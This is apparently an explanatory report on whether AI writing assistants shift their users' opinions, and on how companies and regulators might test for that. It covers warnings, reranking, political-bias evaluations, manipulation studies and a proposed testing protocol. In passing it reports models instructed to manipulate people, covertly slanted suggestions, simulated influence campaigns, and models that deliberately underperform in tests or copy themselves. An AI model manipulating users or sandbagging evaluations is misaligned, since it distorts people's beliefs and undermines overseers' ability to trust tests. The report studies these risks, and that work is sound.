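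The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. If its 1,097 participants were split evenly into four groups (no assistant, an assistant alone, a warning and a debriefing), each group had about 274 people. If participants' earlier opinions correlated 0.8 with their final ones, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 0.14 standard deviations. If the correlation was 0.5, the reduction had to be about 0.21 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

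If the assistant shifted attitudes by 0.4, the experiment would probably have detected the effect of a warning that halved the shift, even with the weaker correlation. If the shift was only 0.2, as in the social media experiment, the experiment would have missed such an effect at least half the time. The result is good evidence that the warnings did not eliminate the shift, but much weaker evidence that they did nothing.

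### Why warnings have worked elsewhere

The team expected the warning to work partly because similar measures had worked against misinformation. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined data from 21 experiments, with 14,133 participants in total, and found that labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6%. But a fact-checker's label is attached to a particular headline, and the reader only has to stop believing that one.

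General warnings have worked less well. In an Irish study of invented COVID-19 stories, some participants first saw a poster reading "think before you share". The poster made no difference to whether they accepted the stories. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) followed up 1,547 of the participants a week after a detailed debriefing. These participants had fewer false beliefs and false memories about the stories than before. Everyone had been debriefed, so some of the decline may be due to time passing.

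A debriefing about a writing assistant has less to correct, because a sentence like "Give every student a fair chance to show what they know" is one-sided but not an invented fact. Even corrections of plain falsehoods often work only partly. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes experiments in which people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids had caused a warehouse fire, and then that the liquids had not caused it. Many still cited the liquids when asked about the explosions. The parent from the earlier example may also have added their own reason to the assistant's sentence, and learning that the assistant was biased gives them no cause to doubt that reason.

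Warnings do seem to help against political chatbots, even though the chatbots' arguments needn't be false. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a model that usually argued against their position on housing or another political topic. Before the conversation, some read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasize one side of an issue. Their attitudes moved 48% less than those of people who had read no warning (margin of error 37% to 60%). Adding to the warning which side the model would take made no detectable difference. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages implying that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party reduced its effect on beliefs by 28%, and people argued back more.

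An experiment with about 1,200 participants can easily fail to detect a warning that works. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, halving the shift meant reducing it by about two points on a 100-point scale. Their second experiment had 1,216 participants, not many more than Williams-Ceci and colleagues had. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, but the confidence interval ran from just below zero to 6.5, so taken alone the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

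If warnings do reduce the influence of chatbots more than that of writing assistants, the reason may be that people can argue with a chatbot. A warned user can dispute its claims, whereas a writer tends to consider only whether they agree with a suggestion, and a warning doesn't change that. Warned chatbot users may also have been reluctant to report that a manipulative AI had influenced them. Researchers could test for the difference by giving the same warning to random halves of two groups, one that chats with a model and one that writes with it. Comparing the two reductions would take about twice as many people per group as measuring one.

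Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might need a warning alongside each biased suggestion. Such a warning would more closely resemble a fact-checker's label, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether it reduces the influence on users' attitudes.

### Disclaimers on AI drafts

Röttger and colleagues tested warnings about ordinary assistants, using 669 new writers and the same procedure as in their main study. Most writers saw a pop-up before they edited the AI paragraph and again before they chose between that paragraph and their own, and they had to acknowledge the pop-up each time. For 154 writers, it described changes that people tend to dislike, e.g. "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Another 160 read about welcome changes, such as clearer writing, and 185 read about both kinds. The rest saw no pop-up.

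Writers who saw no pop-up edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred them to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the pop-up disclaimers reliably changed either figure. With about 160 writers per group and three paragraphs each, the study could easily have missed a rise in editing from 23% to 28%, but probably not a rise to 40%.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the distortions is unlikely to explain why writers accept them. But a writer can believe that AI tends to exaggerate and still think the paragraph in front of them is fine. A stronger test would show writers how readers interpreted that paragraph.

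### Instructing the model, or choosing among its drafts

In a further study, Röttger and colleagues tried to prevent the exaggeration by changing the assistant. Each of 769 writers used an unmodified assistant, one with an extra instruction and one with a filter, in random order. The assistants worked from bullet points, which had produced the most exaggeration earlier, and 2,543 readers rated the resulting texts.

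The 113-word instruction told the model that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and it told the model not to distort their stance. With the instruction, writers seemed 6.2 points more extreme than in their own words, compared with 7.4 points without it (p = .08). Estimating from the p-value, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly zero to 2.5 points. The instruction may have reduced the effect a little, but most of it remained.

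The filter, called reranking, has the model write several drafts and picks one using two reward models, which are models trained to score text. Röttger and colleagues trained both on readers' ratings from the main study. The first uses an AI paragraph to predict where readers would place the writer's stance, from 0 to 100. The second uses the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would have placed that stance if the writer had written the paragraph alone.

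When a writer submits bullet points, the assistant generates two sets of five drafts. The software then calculates how much further from the middle of the scale each draft is than the writer's own paragraph would be:

*δ* = |predicted stance of draft − 50| − |predicted stance of writer's own paragraph − 50|

It multiplies the size of this difference by 0.688 if the draft is more extreme and by 0.448 if the draft is more moderate, because more writers had objected to seeming more extreme than to seeming more moderate. The writer gets the draft with the lowest result.

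If the parent's bullet points suggest a stance of 35, mildly against standardized tests, a draft at 20 is 15 points too extreme and scores 10.3. A draft at 30 is 5 points too extreme and scores 3.4, and one at 42 is 7 points too moderate and scores 3.1. The parent gets the draft at 42 because it has the lowest score. The formula measures only distance from the middle, so it doesn't penalize a draft for switching sides. A draft at 65, mildly in favour of tests, would score a perfect zero, though a model is unlikely to write that from critical bullet points.

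Reranking reduced the exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. However, it also reduced how often writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own, from 58.9% of cases to 48.8%. The drafts' boosts to qualities writers like also shrank, by 27.3% for confidence, 26.9% for clarity and 16.7% for apparent knowledge.

These changes went together because readers' ratings of the qualities are correlated. Paragraphs that seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and, less strongly, more knowledgeable (0.28). The more closely a quality was tied to extremity, the more reranking reduced it. For example, "Tests are unfair to poorer pupils" is clearer, more confident and more extreme than "tests may be unfair to some poorer pupils", so a filter that picks the second sentence reduces clarity and confidence along with extremity. Scoring clarity as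 well might help, but only if one of the ten drafts was both clear and moderate.

Reranking would be harder to use for inline suggestions because the user may not yet have expressed a stance to preserve, as when a parent has typed only "I think standardized tests". A company that wanted to slant its assistant could also use reranking to pick the most slanted draft.

### Changing when and where suggestions appear

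Bhat and colleagues propose showing inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that might change the topic or stance would appear less often and in a sidebar. They also propose offering several alternatives and showing how each would change the text. They did not test these designs, and the closest experiments measured other outcomes.

Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar sequence with 60 people, who had to support a claim, for example that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half used GPT-4 from the start, and half had to produce three ideas before they could open it. The second group's ideas overlapped less with the model's (0.65 against 0.90 on a measure of shared vocabulary), and they felt more ownership of the result. Some of the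 difference in overlap comes from the study's design, since the second group wrote their first ideas before seeing any of the model's. The researchers also supplied the claim rather than asking participants for their own opinions.

Stating a view first doesn't seem to keep the assistant from distorting it in the text. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study had all set out their views before they saw the AI version, and it still exaggerated their stance. Stating a view first might better protect writers' attitudes, because committing to a view can make people less likely to change it. This effect complicates experiments but could be useful in a product.

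Evidence on showing suggestions only on request is mixed, and it concerns writers' sense of ownership, not changes in their opinions. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends on-request suggestions to keep writers in control, though writers who used them still felt less ownership than when writing unaided. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) found no drop in ownership when the system offered suggestions unasked. It raises the possibility that people discard unrequested suggestions more easily because they made no effort to request them.

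Participants in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) found suggestions on the right of the screen easy to ignore. This placement may not reduce the influence if people still read the suggestions, because attitudes in the testing experiment reportedly shifted even among people who accepted none. Layout can clearly affect the text, though. In *AnchoredAI* (2025), people who got feedback as comments attached to passages pasted an average of 35 to 69 words at a time, compared with 186 to 199 for those using a chat panel.

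The most direct way to counter a slant is to offer suggestions from both sides, but apparently nobody has tested how this affects opinions. A parent writing about school tests might see one suggestion that tests give every pupil a fair chance and another that they favour pupils whose families can pay for tutoring. Neither side would have an advantage, though both suggestions would keep the parent on the subject of fairness. The parent might also pick the suggestion they already agreed with and become more certain, so an experiment would have to measure how strongly people hold their views as well as which side they take.

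## What do AI companies and regulators test for now?

AI companies regularly test whether their models treat political views even-handedly, and Google has measured whether its models can change people's minds in conversation. None of the large developers appears to have published a test of whether users' opinions shift after they write with an assistant. European law restricts manipulation by AI systems, but it may not cover an assistant that favours one side by accident.

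| Type of test | Developer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Political prompts from different sides | Anthropic, OpenAI | Whether the model's answers are balanced |
| Simulated influence campaigns | Anthropic | How well a model can run a campaign against simulated people |
| Conversations with real people | Google | Changes in people's attitudes and choices after talking with a model |
| Co-writing with real people | Apparently none published | Changes in people's attitudes after writing with an assistant |

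### Tests of political balance

Anthropic's main political test uses pairs of opposing requests. One prompt might ask for an essay arguing that standardized tests are fair, and the other for an essay arguing that they are unfair. A language model then grades how evenly the answers treat the two sides. The tested model would score poorly if it defended one position at length but gave the other a single sentence. Anthropic runs tests like this before each launch.

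Anthropic published scores for its own and several competitors' models in November 2025. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* lists 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

The scores depend partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading 250 prompts with GPT-5. The two graders' ratings differed most for Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic's stricter grading seems right, since a model that writes an essay for one side and only makes polite remarks to the other is treating the two sides differently.

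In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, examined this figure in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) and found no published number of mirrored prompt pairs, grader or margin of error. The site tried 36 pairs of its own on two of the models, and a grader from outside Anthropic rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed. Even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, so this test can't confirm the 99% figure.

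OpenAI described its own test in October 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from different political positions. A grading model checks the answers for signs of bias, such as the tested model presenting a political opinion as its own or covering only one side. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in everyday use showed any political bias.

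Both companies' tests measure the text a model produces in response to requests, so they could miss a tilt in a writing assistant. Suppose the parent from the earlier example types "I think standardized tests", and a model continues with praise three times out of four. The same model might write equally good essays for and against testing when asked, and so get a perfect score on the paired prompts. The tests could also miss tilts in a model's edits, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that a model's stated opinions don't reliably predict them.

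### Google's tests of manipulation

In September 2025, Google added a formal threshold for manipulation to its rules on severe risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version of those rules, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still labels the threshold exploratory. A model reaches it if, over the course of its interactions with people in certain high-stakes contexts, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in a way that would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale.

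Google assesses each new frontier model against its thresholds before first releasing it outside the company, though it may make exceptions for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. If a model reached the manipulation threshold, Google's rules would require a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable) and internal approval before release.

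An assistant that shifted its users' views on school testing by 0.2 standard deviations would probably fall well short of this threshold. Google also treats manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that somebody is using the model to cause harm. If an email program happens to lean towards one side, nobody may be using it that way. For some risks, including chemical and biological weapons, Google also tracks a lower level of capability that could cause significant but not severe harm, but it has not set one for manipulation.

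The research behind the threshold resembles the co-writing experiments more closely than anything else a large developer has published. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each participant to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, or a model without such instructions. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and observed participants' choices, for example in a simulated investment task.

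The models were least effective at manipulating people on health topics, and success in one area did not predict success in another. The researchers counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts and found the most when they had told the model to be manipulative. King writes that Google bases its manipulation tests of models including Gemini 3 Pro on these evaluations. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among the risks it covers.

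These studies have the baseline and random assignment that a co-writing test would need, and Google has released the materials. But participants talked with the model instead of writing with it. If a model's success at manipulating people about investments doesn't predict its success on health, its success in conversation may not predict how its autocomplete suggestions affect writers' opinions.

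### OpenAI's decision to move persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tracks AI abilities that could cause severe harm. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.

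Under the new criteria, a risk that OpenAI tracks should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". The experiments described earlier show that researchers can measure opinion shifts caused by co-writing. But these shifts would be hard to call instantaneous, and it is still unknown whether they are irremediable.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from its list of risks needing more research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now address persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or through its existing guidelines. An anonymous AI safety researcher told Fortune that the decision was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

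OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the *Model Spec*, and acknowledges in the October 2025 version that the models in its products do not yet fully follow them. A rule against pushing political views is therefore not evidence that a model has no effect on its users' views, even if OpenAI trains the model to follow the rule.

Regulation has since led OpenAI to put manipulation back into its formal risk documents. OpenAI wrote its undated *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. For the other three, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and defines tiers of capability. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

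OpenAI has said that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing models beforehand. That makes sense for influence operations, which may leave evidence such as networks of fake accounts. But if an assistant shifts opinion through ordinary use, no user has broken any rule, so investigators looking for misuse would find nothing. The company would have to survey its users to detect the effect.

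### Anthropic's simulated campaigns

Anthropic tests models for manipulation before release, mainly by checking whether they would help someone run a covert campaign. In simulated conversations that imitated the tactics of such campaigns, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time.

Another Anthropic test measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated influence campaign by itself. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that a version without safeguards scored in the range for "Tier 2", one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared saturated, meaning models already score too close to the top for it to distinguish between them.

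Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that a version with reduced safety training was slightly less capable at such influence campaigns than Mythos 5.1. The ordinary model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than its predecessor, Opus 5, but handled long conversations about influence operations less well. A single score for "political safety" would therefore be misleading, because a model can become more balanced in its answers while becoming more willing to help a propagandist. Neither result measures how the model affects the person writing with it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and its system card again has a section on influence campaigns, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

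Outside researchers have also tested whether models will try to persuade people when asked. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to argue for things like radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them. Because the test measures only attempts to persuade, it would miss the influence an assistant has on users who didn't ask for persuasion.

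### Meta, xAI and companies that sell writing tools

Meta and xAI have published less on the subject. Meta's February 2025 risk framework set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but not for persuasion. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports how often the model answered harmful requests and how easily malicious instructions diverted it from its task. Those tests measure the model's behaviour, not its effect on the user.

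Companies that sell writing tools are best placed to study co-writing. Google dealt with an early case in Gmail, where it stopped autocomplete from suggesting gendered pronouns, Reuters reported in 2018. A Google researcher had typed that he was meeting an investor the following week, and the software had suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Google was checking the suggestions for bias, and it removed the gendered pronouns instead of measuring their effect on users.

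Grammarly, Microsoft and Google have no widely known studies of whether their writing assistants shift users' opinions, though they may run unpublished tests. Testing the underlying model for political bias wouldn't be enough for these products, because a company's own instructions to the model can add bias, as X's did.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

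The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company could not escape it by denying that it wanted to change anyone's behaviour. The other conditions are harder to meet. A parent who becomes half a point more favourable to standardized tests has changed an opinion but may not have decided anything, and it is hard to identify anyone who has suffered significant harm. The Act's introductory text gives damage to health or finances as the main examples of such harm. An assistant whose suggestions favour one side by accident may not be using a "purposefully" manipulative technique. The ban would apply more clearly if a company secretly slanted its suggestions to steer people into a ruinous investment.

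The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering co-writing. Developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. This risk includes distorting the beliefs of large populations, particularly when people are unaware of the influence or can't reasonably detect it, as was the case for most participants in the Cornell experiments.

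However, the code describes a "strategic" distortion, which suggests that someone is pursuing a goal. A developer could reasonably conclude that it has to consider whether someone could use its model as a covertly slanted assistant, but not whether the model has a slight bias that nobody intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the passage on manipulation, and Meta declined to sign.

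### Do AI editing tools fall outside the rules?

The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* presents this gap in regulation as a finding of the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues. In the paper itself, they argue more cautiously that EU law is unlikely to prevent the biases they measured.

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document how it tested the model, but Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that it's unclear whether this includes testing for bias in edited text. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations must also assess systemic risks, but the researchers doubt that biased editing is a systemic risk under the Act, because the Act's examples are things like illegal, false or discriminatory content.

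The Act has strict rules for systems intended to influence elections or voting, including bias testing and human oversight. An editing tool isn't intended for that, even if it has that effect. The Act also requires some publishers to disclose that AI generated a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Disclosure would do little for the writer, who already knows an assistant is involved.

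The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, seems more promising. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They also have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues think judges might not apply these rules to biased editing, because it doesn't clearly violate human rights and the text need not be false or misleading. They also doubt that the EU would enforce the rules against large American companies, although it has fined X €120 million for breaking them.

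The laws can also be read differently, because a negative effect on civic discourse doesn't have to involve a false statement. A platform whose editing tool pushed millions of posts towards one side of a debate could therefore have a risk to assess. The main text of the paper also doesn't discuss the AI Act's ban on manipulation or the code of practice. It describes the Act as not yet in force, although the ban and the duties for general-purpose models already apply.

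These points suggest that existing regulation may cover part of this subject, but they don't show that any company has to run a co-writing test. The Digital Services Act applies to the editing button on a large social network but not to an ordinary word processor, and the AI Act's clearest language on manipulation concerns deliberate influence. Much would depend on evidence that biased tools actually change opinions or votes, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call for research into whether they do.

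### American rules and government research

American rules on political neutrality in AI apply to what the federal government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as a threat to reliable AI. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

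If a federal agency bought the assistant, a hidden instruction to favour one side, like those in the Cornell experiments, would clearly conflict with that principle, but an unintended lean might not. The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public, and it sets no test of whether a product changes users' opinions.

California requires large AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's framework gives examples of severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A gradual shift in opinion about school tests could affect millions of people without causing such an incident.

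Governments have also funded or carried out research on AI persuasion. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute helped run *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. This sample is far larger than that of any co-writing experiment, and large enough to detect quite small differences between models. But the study did not test co-writing, so it did not measure the effect of writing assistants.

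## Should companies test for opinion shift before release, and how?

No published trial seems to have shown whether an ordinary writing assistant changes its users' opinions. A company about to release one is in the best position to find out. The evidence so far seems strong enough to justify a cheap automated check of every release, followed by a trial with people on any issue where the check finds that the assistant favors one side. It doesn't justify holding back a whole model just because nobody has run such a trial.

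### Why test before release

Companies learn about many faults, such as invented dates, because users notice and report them. Complaints are unlikely to reveal a shift in opinion, because about three-quarters of users in the second 2026 Cornell experiment thought the slanted suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

Customers may even prefer an assistant that exaggerates their views. Writers in a study by Röttger and colleagues disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they liked the AI paragraphs less when a filter removed some of the exaggeration. The researchers expect developers to have "little incentive" to build assistants that distort less unless someone can resolve that trade-off. Their result concerns text rather than beliefs, but a company would have no more incentive to fix an assistant that shifted its users' beliefs without annoying them.

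A warning label may not be enough to replace testing. Mor Naaman told Scientific American that his team cautioned people before and after they wrote, and "nothing helped". That experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and warnings have weakened persuasion by chatbots. But some of those warnings would be hard to put on a real product. For example, OpenAI is unlikely to show its customers the warning in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that told people ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's sources and showed OpenAI's Sam Altman beside a politician from that party.

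The number of users matters too. Thousands of newspaper editors have biases that lean in different directions and partly cancel out, but, as Jakesch and colleagues point out, millions of people use the same language model. On a question that divides people evenly, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations is about 2.5 percentage points. If ten million people wrote about that question with the assistant, the side it favoured would gain about 250,000 of them. Jakesch and colleagues also expect this text to enter the training data of later models and make them more opinionated, though they didn't measure this.

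Finally, only the company can test an assistant before release. *Playing with the dials of belief* notes that people outside the major AI providers know little about how the companies configure their assistants, how often they change the settings, or what the overall effects are. Outside researchers can test a product only after people have started using it, and even then they usually can't see its hidden instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues could audit X's "Explain this post" feature only because X had published the feature's instructions.

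### Objections to testing

#### The experiments used slanted assistants

The Cornell team slanted its assistants on purpose and expects most real products to be less opinionated. A sceptic could therefore accept all its results and conclude only that companies shouldn't deliberately slant their assistants.

Naaman answers in Scientific American that "bias explicitly built into AI interactions is a very plausible scenario". Tsirtsis and colleagues also found tilts in models that nobody had told to take sides. Neither point shows that ordinary assistants change minds, so the objection is a good reason to spend little money until a product's text shows a tilt, but not to skip checking the text.

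#### Nobody agrees on what neutral means

*IssueBench*, by Röttger and colleagues, covers 212 political issues taken from real requests to chatbots. Most people would want a model to take a side on the 25 that concern crime or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy. People disagree about whether many of the others have two reasonable sides.

A company that wanted its model to match public opinion would still have to decide which voters to match, and in which country. On the 20 issues where the researchers could compare the models with American voters, all eight models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Jakesch and colleagues call for "a broader democratic discourse" about the opinions a well-designed model should produce.

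This is a serious problem for certifying a text as neutral, but less so for testing opinion shift, because a test can compare people who wrote with the assistant to people who wrote alone. The difference between the two groups measures the shift regardless of which opinion is right. For edits, the baseline is the writer's own draft. If the parent from the earlier example asks for help with a post against standardized tests, the edited post should still be against them.

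Somebody has to judge whether a shift in opinion is harmful. Many people would welcome a shift in favour of a vaccine if it happened because the assistant gave users accurate information. A failed test should therefore lead to a review, with the reasons made public, before the company decides what to do.

#### The slant may come from the product

In the audit of X's feature, Grok's statements backed pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts. The instruction about challenging mainstream narratives accounted for about 20 of those points. If xAI had tested Grok without X's instructions and published a clean result, that result would have been falsely reassuring.

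The company that sells the writing tool should test it with its own instructions to the model in place, even if it bought the model from someone else. A small firm that adds a writing assistant to its email program may have no researchers, so the model's developer could help by testing the model alone and giving customers the drafts and scoring software to repeat the test on their own products.

#### Releases are too frequent

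Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about three months in 2026, and a company can rewrite its product's instructions in an afternoon. A trial that measures people's opinions weeks in advance is too slow to repeat for every new model or change in instructions.

A company can probably run an automated check on every version. It could then repeat the trial with people only when the check's results differ noticeably from those for the last version tested with people, or once a year if they never do. The company would miss some shifts between trials, which is one reason to keep monitoring after release.

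#### Other risks matter more

OpenAI has stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. To count as one, a capability has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas, including biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI named five more for research, such as models that copy themselves and models that deliberately underperform in tests, but persuasion wasn't among them. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue".

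Mowshowitz called OpenAI's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive", but OpenAI's first framework wouldn't have required a co-writing test either. Its critical threshold, which he quotes, was a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. No writing assistant in the experiments came close to that.

OpenAI's argument is reasonable as a claim about how to use the people who prepare for catastrophes. But a company could treat opinion shift as an ordinary product quality issue and assign the work to the staff who already test whether customers like a feature. The objection would then depend on the cost of testing, and recruiting participants is fairly cheap.

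### A protocol in three stages

No company or regulator seems to have published a procedure for testing whether a writing assistant shifts opinions. The protocol below combines methods from existing studies. Its thresholds are judgement calls, because nobody has established how large a shift should worry a company.

| Stage | Comparison | Outcome | Threshold | If the product crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
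| Automated audit of every version | Each draft before and after editing, and the same draft translated into German and back | Tilt of edits and suggestions, and posts that change sides | Tilt of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 60% of one-sided suggestions on the same side | Find the cause, then fix it or run a trial on that issue |
| Co-writing trial | People writing alone, and people using the previous version | Change in attitude since a survey weeks earlier | The whole 90% confidence interval must lie within 0.1 standard deviations of zero | Review the shift, and withhold suggestions on that issue until a new version passes |
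| Holdout group after release | Users randomly kept without the assistant | Attitudes of users who started writing about the issue | The whole 90% interval must lie within 0.05 of zero | Withhold suggestions on that issue and repeat the trial |

#### The automated audit

To test edits, the company needs equal numbers of drafts from supporters and opponents of each policy. Tsirtsis and colleagues used up to 200 drafts from each side, worded the request in three ways and generated five responses to each wording, for a total of up to 6,000 edited posts per issue. With 400 drafts, a tilt of 0.05 is unlikely to result from random rating errors alone.

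To test inline suggestions, the company needs unfinished sentences for the assistant to complete. Some should take no position, such as "I think standardized tests", and the rest should be split evenly between the two sides. If 1,000 independent suggestions took a side, chance alone would rarely produce a split more uneven than 53 to 47, so 60% on one side would be a clear lean. That lean would still be far weaker than the one in the social media experiment, where 86% of complete suggested sentences supported the intended view.

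*IssueBench* could supply the list of issues. It also has 3,916 request templates based on real conversations with chatbots, and it is easy to extend. The templates are all in English, and they ask for whole texts, so a company would have to write its own unfinished sentences for the assistant to complete. People should also check a sample of the scores without knowing which texts the assistant edited, because software may score politeness as support.

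If the audit finds a tilt, the company can look for its source by removing the product's instructions one at a time, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did. The company should fix edits that reverse a writer's position even if they don't change anyone's attitude, because those edits misrepresent the writer.

One of Google's experiments suggests that the audit may not be able to replace the trial with people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the nine Google studies that King summarised. The researchers counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, in a model's replies about public policy. When they told the model to use such tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. Both versions changed more opinions than a set of information cards did, but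 the difference between the two versions was not significant.

Both of Google's versions argued for one side, so the experiment didn't test whether a tilt in the text predicts a shift in opinion. It did show that a plausible measure of a model's text can fail to predict the text's effect on people. The trial should therefore include a few randomly chosen issues on which the audit found no tilt. If opinions shift on those too, the audit is missing something.

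#### The co-writing trial

A few weeks before the test, the company surveys participants' opinions on an issue, hiding it among other topics. It then randomly assigns them to write about the issue with the new version of the assistant, with the previous version or alone, and asks for their opinion again.

To pass, the company has to show that any shift is small, using the equivalence test explained earlier. With 600 people per group and a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers, the 90% interval extends about 0.06 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.03 would pass, while a shift of 0.22, as in the social media experiment, would clearly fail. An estimate of 0.08 would be inconclusive, and the company would have to recruit more people under a rule it had fixed beforehand. Even if the assistant had no effect, about one issue in five would need extra participants.

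The company should also compare how far people in each group moved away from the middle of the scale, because when people on both sides grow more certain, their shifts can cancel out in the average.

If a writing assistant fails the test on one issue, such as the death penalty, the company could turn off suggestions about that issue without withdrawing the whole product. Google did something similar when it stopped Gmail from suggesting gendered pronouns but kept its other suggestions. Some users would find the missing suggestions annoying, but they could still write what they wanted.

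To learn how to fix the assistant, the company could add a static-text control like the one Dolan describes, in which people only read the arguments. If these readers' opinions shift as much as those of people who received the arguments as suggestions, the company should change what the assistant suggests. If they shift less, it could try showing suggestions later or less often.

#### The holdout group

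A trial lasts minutes, but customers may use the product every day. The company should therefore choose a random holdout group before launch, then survey both that group and other users after one month and after six months.

The limit can be stricter here because surveying an existing customer costs less than recruiting a participant. Showing that a shift is smaller than 0.05 takes about 6,900 people per group without a baseline survey. If 5% of users start writing about the issue, and one in twelve of those answers the survey, the company needs about 1.7 million users per group. Twitter's holdout group was that large, but a smaller company would have to accept a limit of 0.1, which requires about 410,000 users per group.

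### What the trials would cost

Jakesch and colleagues paid each participant $1.50 for just under six minutes of writing and questions. The table applies that rate to trials with three groups and excludes staff costs and the recruitment website's fees.

| Aim of the trial | People per group | Cost per issue | Cost for 20 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
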